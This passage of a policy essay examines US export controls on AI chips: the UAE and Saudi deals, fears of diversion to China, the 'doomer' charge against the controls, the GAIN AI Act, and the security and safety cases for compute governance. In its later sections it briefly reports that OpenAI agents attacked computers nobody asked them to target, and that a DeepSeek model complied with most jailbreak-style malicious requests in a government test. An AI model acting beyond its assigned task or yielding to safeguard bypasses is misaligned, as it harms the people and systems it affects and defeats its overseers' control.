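The rule sets no limit on how many chips the listed companies can buy. Bans on supplying chips for particular uses and users, such as weapons programs, still apply. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply again to keep their status. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the secretary of commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. To justify the change, BIS cited the UAE's efforts to protect sensitive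 technology and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. Nvidia executive Ruth Berry told Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, that the company remained committed to the region despite the war.

Saudi Arabia did not get the same exemption. On the day in November 2025 that Humain won approval for 35,000 chips, it said it planned to buy 600,000, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center that xAI would develop with Humain. Humain has since moved forward in smaller steps. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that a system using AMD chips was serving customers. In October, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts, with work to start before the end of the year and larger installations to follow from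 mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 of those megawatts are for an American customer that Humain did not name.

Jensen Huang, who had personally promoted many of these projects, stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Two analysts cited in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) expected the existing deals to survive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute pointed out that the deals rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment thought Nvidia would focus more on compliance and announce fewer new deals.

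### The case for separate deals

Sacks, who helped negotiate the Emirati agreement, argued that Chinese companies were catching up fast and that the winner would be "the country that builds its partner ecosystem the fastest". This is a version of the American-stack argument that selling US chips widely keeps foreign developers dependent on US technology and so protects US leadership. A customer denied US chips might build its data centers around Huawei chips and later find it expensive to switch. The Middle East Institute makes a similar case for the Gulf, where American cloud companies can serve customers in Asia and Africa from US-approved sites. The Commerce Department says that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE.

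Separate deals also let Washington ask for more. The AI Diffusion Rule offered every middle-group country the same allowances for meeting the same standards. In bilateral talks, the administration could consider what each partner had to offer. The UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in American technology, energy and infrastructure, and later supported a war. A poorer country that was just as careful with its chips could not have matched that.

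But the approach was slow. G42 waited six months for its first license, and the first advanced chips took a year to reach the UAE. The same few senior officials also had to deal with each country in turn, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule's terms were at least public.

### Diversion to China

The loudest objections came from China hawks, who feared that chips sent to the UAE would end up in China and that Chinese companies would rent chips in the UAE. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements went ahead. These critics wanted tighter controls than the administration did, but their complaint was about Huawei, and they did not call for slowing down AI.

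There were reasons to worry about G42 in particular. Until 2024 it built data centers with Huawei equipment, and its investment arm held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report about a 2022 American intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation false and defamatory.

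The company's defenders answer that it has changed. It began removing its Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese holdings in 2024, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board. Sacks said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. These points reasonably address the fear of smuggling, since an American operator would notice if thousands of its servers disappeared.

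They are less convincing on remote access, because no hardware has to move. The Star reported that some American officials thought the security conditions in the May 2025 accord were not detailed enough. When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain that November, it required both to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Outsiders cannot easily judge how rigorous those requirements are. BIS later saw a gap in its general rules, and in November 2026 it began requiring licenses for chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

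### Moving computing abroad

Other critics objected to putting so much computing power outside the United States, even in a friendly country. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data center secure. The AI Diffusion Rule had dealt with this concern by making American operators keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, a requirement that the July 2026 exemption does not include.

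The administration replies that the UAE also pays for data centers in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* reports that the UAE has committed to match its own spending with investment in American AI infrastructure. The Gulf states also have plenty of the money and energy that AI companies need. But matching the spending does not guarantee an even split of the chips. When Nvidia cannot make enough for everyone, sending a chip to Abu Dhabi means an American data center has to wait for one, regardless of who paid for the data center.

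### Dependence on monarchies

The deals also put a great deal of computing power in states where a few members of ruling families control both the government and the main AI company. Tahnoon is the UAE president's brother and security adviser. Hawkins and colleagues reported that some American officials doubted the wisdom of sending advanced AI to Gulf states with questionable human rights records.

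Critics also suspect private money influenced the decisions. Mattone reports that entities linked to Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the president's inauguration. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July 2026 exemption corrupt, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it "could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. The timing of the purchase is a fair reason for Congress to investigate, but it doesn't show that the administration would have decided differently without it, since the American-stack argument and the UAE's help against Iran could have led to the same policy.

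Supporters respond to the worry about dependence by saying that American companies will run most of the data centers and that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors. That argument was stronger in 2025, when the draft deal reserved four-fifths of the chips for American companies. Since July 2026, the UAE's armed forces and other government agencies have been able to buy advanced chips directly, without a license or an American operator.

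## The case that the controls were doomer policy

When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, it said the rule burdened companies and offended allies. Within weeks, David Sacks added another objection, saying that people who feared AI itself had written the rule and were now posing as China hawks. By September, Nvidia was calling the rule "doomer science fiction". The charge grew out of earlier complaints by people with other concerns.

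### Andreessen and Horowitz at the White House

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. In May 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz met senior White House staff to discuss AI. Inside Analysis quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that November that the officials planned "full government control". He said they told him not to bother with start-ups because there would be two or three large companies, controlled by the government. A month later he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials meant to wrap those companies "in a government cocoon" and protect them from competition. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog, reprinted those remarks.

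Horowitz gave his own version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He recalled telling an official that AI is math, so restricting models would mean outlawing some kinds of math. Horowitz said he was shocked when the official replied that the government could do that and had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's description, according to TechCrunch, though he acknowledged having been in a room with officials and other companies. Altman had reasons to deny a plan that would have favored OpenAI, but Andreessen also had an interest, as an investor in the start-ups that the plan would have hurt. Horowitz's version supports only part of Andreessen's, because an official who says the government has the power to classify research is not necessarily announcing a plan to do so.

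Neither man's account of the meeting was about chip exports or human extinction. In a *New York Times* interview that Mind Matters quotes, Andreessen said he feared that officials wanted to control AI to prevent "hate speech or misinformation". His complaint was about political control of a concentrated industry. Officials could have wanted that control without fearing a rogue AI, and many people with that fear have no interest in policing speech.

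### Nvidia's January 2025 statement

Nvidia attacked the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, the day it came out (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*). In a company statement, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". He praised the first Trump administration and accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition".

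Finkle called the rule's stated purpose a pretext, though he did not use the word "doomer". He wrote that the rule was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and would do nothing for American security. He suggested that its hidden motive was bureaucratic control of the market, which is closer to Andreessen's complaint than to complaints about effective altruism. One of his examples, that the rule covered technology found in gaming PCs, was weak because BIS had largely exempted that technology.

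### The All-In episode

Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the All-In podcast, set out the fullest version of the charge on May 31, 2025, in the episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. According to a transcript, he began by conceding that worries about lost jobs and uncontrollable superintelligence were legitimate, but said that some people were hyping them far beyond the evidence because they had an agenda.

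Sacks described a "very tightly wound network" made up of the effective altruism movement, Biden's AI staff, and Anthropic. Most of his evidence concerned funding, family ties and jobs. Open Philanthropy funded many organizations that Sacks considered fronts for one ideology. Holden Karnofsky, who had set it up for Dustin Moskovitz, is married to an Anthropic co-founder who is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two Biden officials, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, had also gone to work at Anthropic. Sacks called Chhabra probably the most powerful AI staffer in the administration, and Kelly had been the founding director of the government's AI Safety Institute.

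Turning to policy, he said the network's goal was "global AI governance". He told listeners that a quick search on "global compute governance" would turn up its main elements: control of access to computing hardware, safety regulation, international agreements, and ethical and social aims written into policy. He found a match for each in Biden's record, citing an executive order on AI, a safety institute, a series of international summits and the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. Like Andreessen, he thought this would have left two or three approved companies, and he added that they would have had to build "woke values" into their models.

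Finally, he argued that the rule made no sense as a policy against China. The United States could draw the Gulf states into its orbit or drive them into China's, and he said the Biden administration had done the latter by refusing them chips. He concluded that the rule's authors must have wanted something else:

- They feared the spread of AI and wanted "to lock down compute", whoever the buyer was.
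- They knew this would not persuade a Trump administration.
- They therefore presented themselves as China hawks, which Sacks called "a convenient rebranding".

The hosts disagreed about why people issue such warnings. Palihapitiya suggested that Anthropic's tended to come when it was raising money. Friedberg said that fear is a good way to gain power during a large social change. Sacks replied to Palihapitiya that he thought Anthropic's people believed their warnings "all the time", even if they timed their press releases. His theory therefore implies that they are misleading Republicans about how much they care about China, but not that they are lying about their fear of AI.

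Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, published a long and irritated rebuttal. He accused Sacks of treating several groups as one conspiracy: people worried about extinction, people worried about jobs, supporters of diversity programs and opponents of the Gulf deals. He pointed out that Anthropic had not asked for a pause in AI development, and that Amodei had argued so insistently for beating China that many people in the safety movement thought he had sold out. He added that Sacks had left out Anthropic's policy staff with Republican ties. Mowshowitz conceded that reasonable people could disagree about the Gulf deals.

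Another of his statements partly supports Sacks. He thought the main purpose of the AI Diffusion Rule was to hold back China, and that a secure American lead would give the United States more freedom to find a solution to the extinction risk. So at least one prominent person who fears AI favored the controls partly because of that risk. But he favored them because they would work against China, and a person can hold both concerns without using one to disguise the other.

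The rule's design, from which Sacks drew his inference, also has a more ordinary explanation. A worldwide license requirement was one way to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Sacks also exaggerated in saying that Biden's policy amounted to telling Gulf states they could not have the chips or build data centers. The national cap alone would have allowed the UAE tens of thousands of H100s. The rule would have frustrated a country that wanted millions, so the fear that it might turn to China was reasonable. That risk makes the rule a questionable way to compete with China, but officials could have sincerely chosen it for that purpose.

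### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia first used the word "doomer" in its public statements during a fight over another measure, the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence). In early September 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed adding the act to the annual defense bill. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsored it, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, submitted a matching amendment to the House Rules Committee.

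The act would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Under the amendment (U.S. Congress, 2025), a company applying for a license to sell advanced chips to an arms-embargoed country or a "country of concern" would have had to certify that Americans had first refusal. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counts about two dozen countries of concern, including China. The company would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*. It could not have offered foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

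Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese internet company. According to MeriTalk, it would first have to offer them publicly to American customers, who would have 15 days to decide. If an American start-up wanted 2,000, it would get them. Nvidia could apply to export the rest only if no other American orders were waiting, and BIS could still refuse the license.

Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* quotes a further statement in which the company called the AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump had already dropped, "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" that "should not be revived". Nvidia also accused "pundits" of feeding Congress "fake news" about a chip shortage. Its general counsel,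 Tim Teter, had reportedly said something similar in July.

Tripp Mickle and Cade Metz reported in The New York Times (2025) that these attacks shocked Republicans who supported the measure. According to TheFly's summary of their article, Nvidia was depicting a Republican proposal as the product of left-wing paranoia. Banks had promoted the measure on Steve Bannon's podcast, where he said he didn't know how anybody could be against it. His office circulated a *National Review* article under a headline that doesn't mention doomers, *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025).

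The label fits this bill poorly. The bill would have kept more chips in American data centers without limiting how they were used, a strange choice for someone trying to slow AI down. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, did support it, but the group's president, Brad Carson, argued that chips were scarce and that each one sold abroad was one the United States could not use "to accelerate American R&D and economic growth". His colleague MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, pointed out that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, that was more powerful than the H100.

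Nvidia had grounds for comparing the GAIN AI Act to the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* also argued that the act would revive important features of the rule. A policy clause in the bill called for restricting exports to "foreign entities" in general while Americans were waiting for the same chips, although the certification applied only to sales to embargoed countries and countries of concern. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill was protectionism and could distort supply chains, and Brookings thought it could weaken American leadership in AI. None of these criticisms depends on whether the bill's supporters were influenced by effective altruism.

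The White House opposed the act from the start. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported in September that Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop it because the administration thought it would undermine its plan to sell American technology around the world. On October 9 the Senate passed the defense bill 77 to 20 with the act in it, but the House version did not include it. Supporters also introduced it as a separate bill, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). In November the White House was asking Congress to reject the measure, according to investingLive's *White House wants Congress to oppose export-restrictions targeting Nvidia chips to China* (2025).

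In early December Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited Washington and argued against the act to President Trump and to lawmakers, who left it out of the final defense bill. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that Huang called that decision "wise" and said the act was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI Diffusion Rule. He added that he supported export controls in general. It is hard to know how much his visit mattered, since the White House had been lobbying against the act for more than two months and the House had never adopted it.

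### From chip exports to Anthropic

Sacks kept making the charge, but it had less and less to do with chips. In November 2025 he wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent more than $1 billion turning Americans against AI. His source was the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes Open Philanthropy's reply that AI has enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", a view it said leaders across the political spectrum share. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the donors talk about. If he is right, the donors either failed to spread their own concerns or were not the main cause of the public's distrust.

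At Davos in January 2026, Sacks called AI pessimism a "self-inflicted injury". Bove (2026) reports in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* that he was criticizing state AI laws and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers. Such a moratorium would restrict AI development in the United States, which neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor the GAIN AI Act would have done.

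On March 1 Sacks brought up the 2024 meetings again, now as an argument against one company, Anthropic. He reposted a clip of Andreessen's interview with Weiss, wrote "True", and asked readers to guess where Biden's AI staff had gone to work afterward. His answer was Anthropic. Two days earlier Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after a dispute over the military's use of it.

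On December 1, 2026, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Huang behind closed doors about export controls and smuggling. They questioned Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, the next day. ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, Huang had named Teter as the person responsible for compliance. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Teter told lawmakers that "it really wasn't him" (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*, 2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman, thought Nvidia probably still had the internal controls of a video game chip company.

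Nvidia also had a lot of money at stake. In May 2025 it announced a $4.5 billion charge after the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China (Fortune, 2025). During the fight over the GAIN AI Act, *The New York Times* put Nvidia's possible AI chip sales to China at up to $50 billion over the following year. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) found that Teter had helped direct nearly $10.5 million of lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association to protect the industry's sales to China.

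This is a good reason to check Nvidia's factual claims, but it does not refute the company's argument. Adelstein told Roytburg that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. By the same reasoning, an argument is no weaker because whoever makes it profits from it.

### Four premises

Taken together, these statements make an argument with four premises:

1. People from the AI safety movement designed the controls.
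2. They wanted to centralize AI or slow it down, and China was at most a secondary concern.
3. The danger they feared is unreal, or too remote to justify the cost.
4. Spreading American chips around the world serves the country better than restricting them.

The conclusion that the controls were bad policy depends mostly on the last two. The AI Diffusion Rule was a mistake if selling chips widely serves the United States better, and worth keeping if it doesn't, regardless of whether China hawks or effective altruists wrote it or what their reasons were.

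Authorship and motive matter more for deciding whom to trust. Most members of Congress cannot judge how much a given chip would help the Chinese military, so they rely on experts. An expert who wants fewer chips in the world for some other reason may cite evidence about China selectively, perhaps without noticing. Sacks can fairly ask Republicans to consider this, but they should consider it just as carefully when the expert works for a company that sells the chips.

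Official records and the careers of the people involved can help establish whether people from the safety movement designed the controls. Most of the evidence Sacks gave on the podcast is poorly suited to answering that question. A job at Anthropic after leaving government shows little about what an official believed while writing a rule, since AI companies have reason to hire people who know AI policy.

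What officials intended is also a question of fact, though a harder one because people have mixed motives. Centralizing AI is different from slowing it down, since a government that protected two or three companies from competition and gave them plenty of chips might speed them up. The AI Diffusion Rule gives some support to the charge of centralization, because it let large American cloud companies build abroad on terms that local competitors could not easily get. It gives much less support to the charge that officials wanted to slow AI in general, because American companies could still train models of any size at home.

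The premise about danger combines a forecast with a judgment about values. Nvidia's phrase "science fiction" implies that there is nothing to fear, but Sacks does not go that far. On the podcast he accepted that there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control. He put the chance of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30% and thought the other risk was much less likely. He gave no figure for it, but suppose it is 3%. Write C for how bad it would be if China won and E for how bad it would be if humanity lost control of AI. The two risks are equally serious when:

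0.30 × C = 0.03 × E, so E = 10 × C

On these numbers, losing control is the greater worry for anyone who thinks it would be more than ten times as bad as a Chinese victory. Forecasts can't settle whether it would be that bad. The comparison also leaves out how much a particular control would change each probability, which is what a policymaker most needs to know. A control that kept China behind and also allowed more time for safety work would reduce both risks. Sacks's case against the AI Diffusion Rule therefore depends on his claim that the rule would have helped China.

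He also called government use of AI to control its citizens probably the "single greatest dystopian risk" of the technology. That view is a reason to dislike any worldwide licensing system for computing power, even one that worked exactly as BIS intended. Critics of his story about effective altruists have not answered this concern, which they could share without believing the story.

### The American-stack argument

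The last premise, and the one Nvidia has pressed most consistently, is the American-stack argument. GamesBeat quotes Huang's short version from May 2025: "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI."

The "stack" is the set of layers on which an AI product runs, from chips through programming tools to models and applications. Developers who use Nvidia's chips generally write their software for CUDA. As more developers do so, more tools and trained engineers become available for CUDA, which gives the next developer a stronger reason to choose it. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting software, which takes time and money. Sacks compared this to app stores, where the biggest one wins.

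On this view, export controls could therefore do lasting harm. A customer who cannot buy American chips has to switch to a Chinese platform only once. After that, the customer's engineers write software for that platform, which makes it more attractive to everyone else. Nvidia applied this reasoning to China itself in August 2025, when it wrote that "America's full-stack platform must remain the global standard" and that stopping H20 sales had only held back the United States. Tom's Hardware (2025), reporting on the post, noted that Chinese companies had reportedly smuggled in a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips in three months. The smuggling suggests that Chinese developers continued to rely on CUDA for a while despite the restrictions.

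Much of this is a factual dispute about whether Chinese chips are good and plentiful enough to replace American ones, whether customers who switch ever come back, and whether American chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, turning away one foreign buyer costs it little revenue, and the chip goes to another customer who probably also uses CUDA. Carson said this was the case in 2025, while Nvidia insisted that its foreign sales deprived Americans of nothing.

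The American-stack argument also has a difficulty that its supporters seldom discuss, which is that dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage only if it might someday withhold that technology. Export controls are how it would do so. If Washington promised never to use them, the United States would still have the commercial benefits of a dominant platform, but much less influence over its customers. The argument therefore supports generous licensing with conditions better than it supports having no controls. The Gulf deals, at least as Washington first designed them, took this approach.

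The case is stronger for the Gulf than for China. G42 had to give up Chinese hardware to get American chips, and Washington has some say over what happens in G42's data centers. A Chinese company can use American chips to train models that compete with American ones while its government pays for a domestic replacement, then switch when it is ready. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing criticized the newer approach to chip sales for assuming that "what's good for American companies is inherently good for U.S. national security". In Abu Dhabi, a larger American market share may well serve U.S. security. In China, a larger market share for Nvidia also means more computing power for the country that the controls are supposed to hold back, and how to weigh the two is partly a question of values.

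## Two cases for chip controls: rivalry with China and the safety of AI

David Sacks accused people who fear AI of posing as China hawks. The two groups often support the same license requirements, but for different reasons, and those reasons lead them to different policies on most questions other than shipments to China.

### The security hawks

The hawks reason that advanced AI helps a state fight wars, spy on rivals, break into their computers and strengthen its economy. AI needs chips, and the best ones come from American and allied companies. Since China is a rival, the hawks argue, it should get fewer of them. Senator Jim Banks made the point on Steve Bannon's podcast, whose populist right-wing audience probably includes few effective altruists, while promoting the GAIN AI Act. He said that no policy could be more "America First" than keeping American chips away from enemies who would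 turn them against the United States.

David Feith (2026), of the Hudson Institute, gave the Senate Banking Committee a fuller version of this argument in June 2026. He said that talent, capital, energy, data and computing power would all help decide the contest with China, and conceded that China had world-class engineers and enormous energy resources. But he thought computing power, in which the United States and its allies were well ahead, was likely to be decisive. Washington also has more influence over computing power than over any of the other factors, since it can do little about the number of Chinese engineers or power stations.

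Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, wrote an op-ed in January 2025 with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quotes their judgment that Huawei's best chips were "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's. They also knew of no significant cluster of Huawei chips outside China, which suggested that Huawei was struggling to supply its own country. This counters the American-stack argument, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will not switch to Huawei if it has no chips to sell. John Moolenaar, of the House China committee, also had China in mind when he asked for guardrails on the Gulf deals.

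Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on how competition with China might turn out, makes some of the most specific claims about military use. It reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Its example for cyber operations is Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them without human help. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. In both examples, the danger comes from the people using the AI, which does what they want.

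Democrats also make the economic case. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, called keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China the "best tool we have to outcompete China". Wilkins concludes from such remarks that talk of national security conceals an effort to protect American economic dominance. But the effort is fairly open. Wilkins also quotes a 2025 congressional report that describes US policy since 2018 as sustaining American leadership in chips and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities. There may be good objections to that goal, but it has nothing to do with fear of AI.

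### Computing power as a point of oversight

The safety case starts with the risk that a company builds an AI system it cannot control. A government would need a way to notice and intervene. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to track because they are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are a better target because few companies can make them and a seller can keep a physical object from a particular user. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. Large training runs are easy to detect because they often take thousands of chips in data centers that use a lot of power.

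Several of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper lists many ways to use these properties. Cloud companies could report large training runs, and governments could keep an international registry of chips. Several parties could share control of a cluster, so that none could start a risky training run alone. The list also includes changing the overall pace of AI progress.

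Sacks had told podcast listeners to search for "global compute governance", and this is the kind of paper they would have found. It partly supports his account, since it discusses slowing AI and controlling who gets chips. But it prescribes no specific policies, and its authors disagreed about which would be desirable. It also lists the concentration of power, the danger Sacks warned about, among the main risks of compute governance. To reduce the risks, it recommends leaving small-scale computing alone and regularly reviewing which technologies to control.

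Export controls do only part of what the paper describes. They can keep a chip from a Chinese buyer, but they don't reveal what an approved buyer trains on it, and they don't oversee the American data centers where companies train most of the leading models.

Hawks have nonetheless taken up some tools similar to those safety advocates want. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including periodic location checks, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. The bill would help officials find smuggled chips, but safety advocates would also like to know what the chips are doing, which is harder to check and raises more privacy concerns.

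Any form of compute governance also weakens as training gets cheaper. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost a sixty-fourth as much in three years:

$100 million ÷ (4 × 4 × 4) ≈ $1.6 million

Controls on large clusters can therefore delay a dangerous capability, but not for long, so it matters what people do with that time.

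### Buying time

Many safety advocates want the United States to have a lead because they hope it will allow more caution. Anthropic argues in *2028* that if American and Chinese companies are closely matched, each will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. When ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, asked Amodei how he reconciled export controls with his fear of a race, he replied that evenly matched rivals would have nothing to restrain them. Finviz quotes him telling the news site Axios that cutting off China's chip supply "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly".

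The length of the American lead matters a great deal. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the lead at several months or more and thought that tighter controls, along with measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Four months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies slowed down enough to lose a year while Chinese companies did not, a six-month lead would turn into a six-month lag, but an 18-month lead would still leave them six months ahead. On this view, chip controls give American companies time to be cautious without falling behind.

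The plan works only if someone chooses to use the lead to be more cautious. American companies also race one another, and being far ahead of China does not change that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few unconstrained companies competing for market share and investors' money, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei accepts that companies would need to coordinate and that some coordination would require government support. But many officials who support chip controls want the lead for its own sake. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies like advanced chips, and someone with that goal has little reason to give up a year of it.

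Anthropic gives another safety reason to keep Chinese companies behind: they take fewer precautions. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies published any safety test results in 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These numbers are about misuse, and they come from a company that competes with DeepSeek. They don't show that American companies can control their own systems. Amodei's main example of dangerous behavior in September 2026 involved OpenAI, an American company with plenty of chips, whose swarm of agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack.

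### Anthropic's case to the government

Anthropic is the most prominent company to support the controls, and the one Sacks placed at the center of his network. Amodei's January 2025 essay appeared just after DeepSeek's R1 model had led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. He replied that cheaper training does not make chips less important. If a new technique lets a company get the same result for $5 million instead of $10 million, the company spends the savings on a smarter model. If the United States and China both learn the technique, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much computing power.

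Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and probably to arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips, while China would have them only if the controls failed, since smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of trade but would find it hard to hide even $10 billion. He feared that, with the chips, China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one, because AI systems could help build better ones.

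He called the controls "existentially important", but the danger he described was Chinese military dominance, and the essay does not discuss losing control of AI. The comments that Anthropic filed on the AI Diffusion Rule that April do not discuss it either. The company predicted that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". The comments' section on risk concerned adversaries, especially people seeking biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps toward such weapons, but still made several critical errors.

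Anthropic's recommendations also fit a policy aimed at China. The company wanted BIS to lower the 1,700-chip limit on orders that need no license, spend more on enforcement and let countries with good security move to a less restricted group. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to reach an agreement with Washington before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips.

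Some of Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was weak. It cited a smuggler who hid processors in a fake pregnancy belly, but those were Intel models for personal computers. It also cited an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China. That is about $226 per chip, compared with about $23,500 for an H100 by Anthropic's own figures. Its better example was an alleged $390 million scheme, under prosecution in Singapore, to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

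The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, made a very different argument. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* first discusses how the rule relates to catastrophic AI risks, "especially the role of a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development". The response also proposes changes to the rule's chip allocations and its definition of controlled models.

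Amodei had a safety reason for supporting the controls, and Anthropic left it out of its filing. Sacks might say that the company had the same motives as MIRI and hid them. But Amodei gave his safety reason in a ChinaTalk interview about R1, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were trying to hide it. More likely, Anthropic chose the arguments it thought the Trump administration would care about, as companies that lobby usually do. The filing is therefore a poor guide to Amodei's full views, but its arguments could still be correct.

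Amodei's position changed in September 2026, when he wrote that AI companies must slow down, citing the attack by OpenAI's agents and the growing ability of AI systems to build their successors. He also wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He still supported chip controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping AI development and calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he also listed chip export controls among the measures that could slow AI worldwide.

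Sacks had accused the network around Anthropic of wanting exactly this a year and a half earlier. He can now cite Amodei's own words, which weakens the defense people made in 2025 that the company had not asked for a pause. But Amodei attributes his change of mind to the events of 2026, which cannot explain why anyone supported the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

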